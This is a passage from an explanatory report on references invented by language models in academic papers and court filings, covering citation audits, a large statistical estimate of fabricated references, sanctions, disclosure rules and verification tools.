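One solution is to examine each suspicious reference by hand, as Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo (2026) did in *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* for the papers published at four computing conferences in 2021 and 2025. Their software searched several databases for each reference and set aside every exact match, which left about five to ten references per paper. They compared each of these with the closest match, ignoring small errors such as misspellings or a few missing words. If they still had no match, they searched the web,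 then checked the cited pages of the journal or conference volume.

The last step reveals the most. Suppose a reference gives the title "Faster Sparse Solvers for Graphics Chips" and a page range. If those pages contain a paper by the same authors called "Accelerating Sparse Solvers on GPUs", the work is real and a person or software has rephrased its title. If they contain an unrelated paper by other people, and no similar work turns up elsewhere, the reference is probably invented.

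Bienz and colleagues found no references of either kind in the 2021 papers. In the 2025 papers, they found 38, spread across 13 of 353 papers (3.7%). The 38 include rephrased titles of real works, so not all of them are invented. They also found 46 references in 2025, and none in 2021, for which most of the listed authors were wrong. One of the invented works shared its title with an unfinished paper, with empty figures, that someone had uploaded to the website ResearchGate on the day of the conference's submission deadline.

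The other solution is statistical. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (May 2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers, too many to check by hand. Software looked for each title in two large databases and accepted close matches, which accounted for 95.1% of the references. A language model then removed items that weren't academic works, such as news articles, and corrected titles that the software had misread. This reduced the unmatched share to 1.54%, and a search of Google Scholar reduced it further.

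The share of references with no match had been roughly stable until late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the researchers treated that level as the normal rate of errors and counted only the excess as invented by a model. For example, if 10 in every 1,000 references had no match before ChatGPT and 14 have none now, the estimate is four invented references per 1,000, though the method can't identify which ones.

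### Invented references in 2.5 million papers

The table shows the estimates for August 2025. Three of the collections consist of preprints, which authors post online before peer review. PubMed Central contains published journal articles, and its figures come from a 10% sample.

| Collection | Share of references invented | Number that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computing) | 0.39% | 3,353 |
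| bioRxiv (biology) | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN (social sciences and law) | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central (medicine and biology) | 0.27% | 8,140 |

If the trend continued to December, the four collections gained 146,932 invented references in 2025. Almost two-thirds of the August total came from peer-reviewed journals, mostly because PubMed Central is so large. The rise was steepest from mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT's release, and hadn't levelled off when the data ended.

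The invented references are spread across many papers, with only a few in most of them. The share of papers with at least one unmatched reference rose by between 2 and 23 percentage points, depending on the collection. The share with at least half their references unmatched rose by at most two points, at SSRN. This suggests that many authors accept a few suggestions from a model without checking them, and that fully generated papers account for little of the problem. Authors who cited invented references had published less than their peers, and such references were more common in papers by one person or a small team.

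Language models are the most likely main cause of the rise in the unmatched share, though something else, such as slower indexing of new publications, could also have raised it. Papers that showed more signs of AI-assisted writing had more unmatched references, and the same was true of subfields (a correlation of 0.44). The zero count that Bienz and colleagues found for 2021 also supports this explanation.

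The estimate is probably too low in one respect, because the researchers accepted a title as real if Google Scholar showed several papers citing it. An invented reference that other authors have copied would pass this test. The study also found that more and more unmatched titles already appear in Google Scholar because some paper cites them, so an author who checks a reference there can wrongly conclude that it is real.

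The rates are far below those in the citation audits described earlier, which measured models' output before anyone checked it. Authors write many references themselves and presumably delete some of the bad ones that models produce. The data end in August 2025, so they don't cover the latest models. Bienz and colleagues tried to make ChatGPT 5 invent an entire reference and failed every time, although its references still contained wrong authors and extra words in titles.

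### What the cases show, and what they leave out

These cases show that false evidence can pass professional review. A chief prosecutor, a trial judge in a murder case and the reviewers of 13 conference papers approved documents that contained it. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* examined the published versions of 2,241 biology preprints with unmatched references and found that 85% of those references remained.

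Court cases can't show how often AI use leads to false citations, because nobody knows how many false citations go unnoticed or how many filings involve AI. Charlotin doesn't think there are many cases, "all things considered". Social Science Space described the known cases as a tiny share of US litigation, but considered the undetected ones the real danger.

Detection also depends on who checks the evidence, and in most of the cases above an opponent found the error. No one questioned the CPS record for more than five months, until a legal challenge brought it to the boy's lawyers. Most decisions to prosecute never face such a challenge. *Прецедент, якого не існує* (2026), an article in the Ukrainian legal newspaper Закон і Бізнес, reports Lee's warning that the known UK cases may be a small part of the total because many lower-court decisions are never published.

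The known cases probably also overrepresent nonexistent sources, because proving that a source doesn't exist is much easier than proving that someone has misreported a real one. Burton's *AI Hallucinations Dominate as the Key Challenge in Legal Cases* analysed 342 entries in Charlotin's database and found that 91% included nonexistent cases or citations. But when Fan and colleagues tested models with web search, unsupported claims were far more common than faulty references.

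If lawyers' use of AI produces a similar mixture, courts are missing most of the misreported sources. This inference could be wrong because Burton's entries are from an earlier period, when more people may have used models without search, and because lawyers may correct misreadings before they file. Still, *LLM hallucinations in the wild* also describes misreported sources as the more common problem in research, and its method can't detect them.

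### Rules, penalties and whether they work

Courts disagree about whether AI needs its own rules. The Fifth Circuit considered requiring filers to certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a person had checked its output. It dropped the idea after commenters pointed out that lawyers already have a duty to be accurate. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes a new state court rule that requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and that their citations are accurate. The rule applies whether or not the filer used AI, so nobody has to prove how an error arose.

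Penalties vary widely. According to Vaquill AI, 116 of the 587 US entries involving lawyers led to a professional sanction. The median sum recorded in the database is $3,000 and the highest is about $110,000, including payments of the other side's legal fees. In June 2026, another federal appeals court fined lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months.

There is little sign that penalties alone deter people. The number of US cases involving lawyers rose steeply in the two years after *Mata*, despite heavy publicity. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* reports that an Alabama lawyer promised not to cite another invented case, then cited one in "the very next sentence". The CPS already had strict rules on AI, including human checks, when its prosecutor relied on *R v J*, and it had admitted its first incident two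 months earlier. It has since reminded staff to take case law only from reliable legal sources. Penalties may still have prevented some cases, since AI use grew quickly over the same period and errors might otherwise have risen faster.

Disclosure rules have been no more effective at conferences. All four conferences studied by Bienz and colleagues required authors to acknowledge any use of generative AI, but none acknowledged using it for references. In one paper, a link to a real source ended with a tag that ChatGPT adds, although the authors had disclosed using AI only for grammar. Some authors may also have copied invented references from elsewhere without using AI themselves, which a disclosure rule wouldn't catch.

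arXiv's moderators screened out some invented references, but about 79% still got through. The manuscripts they rejected had invented references at 4.5 times the rate of accepted ones. The moderators don't systematically check reference lists, so these figures are weak evidence of how well a dedicated check would work.

Running such a check on every document is now practical. Bienz and colleagues designed their software for authors and reviewers as well as for research, and it doesn't use AI, which many conferences forbid reviewers to use. They also suggest that conferences reject papers with invented references without reviewing them and require proof that hard-to-find sources exist. For legal work, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes free tools from the non-profit Free Law Project that compare citations with court records.

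Routine checks could remove most nonexistent sources, but no study covered here compares courts or journals that use them with similar ones that don't. The apparent fall in court cases in 2026 doesn't show whether the checks work, because models improved while courts were adding rules and penalties. Checking only whether the cited decisions exist would have missed most of the false citations in *Fletcher*, because they attributed false quotations to real decisions.
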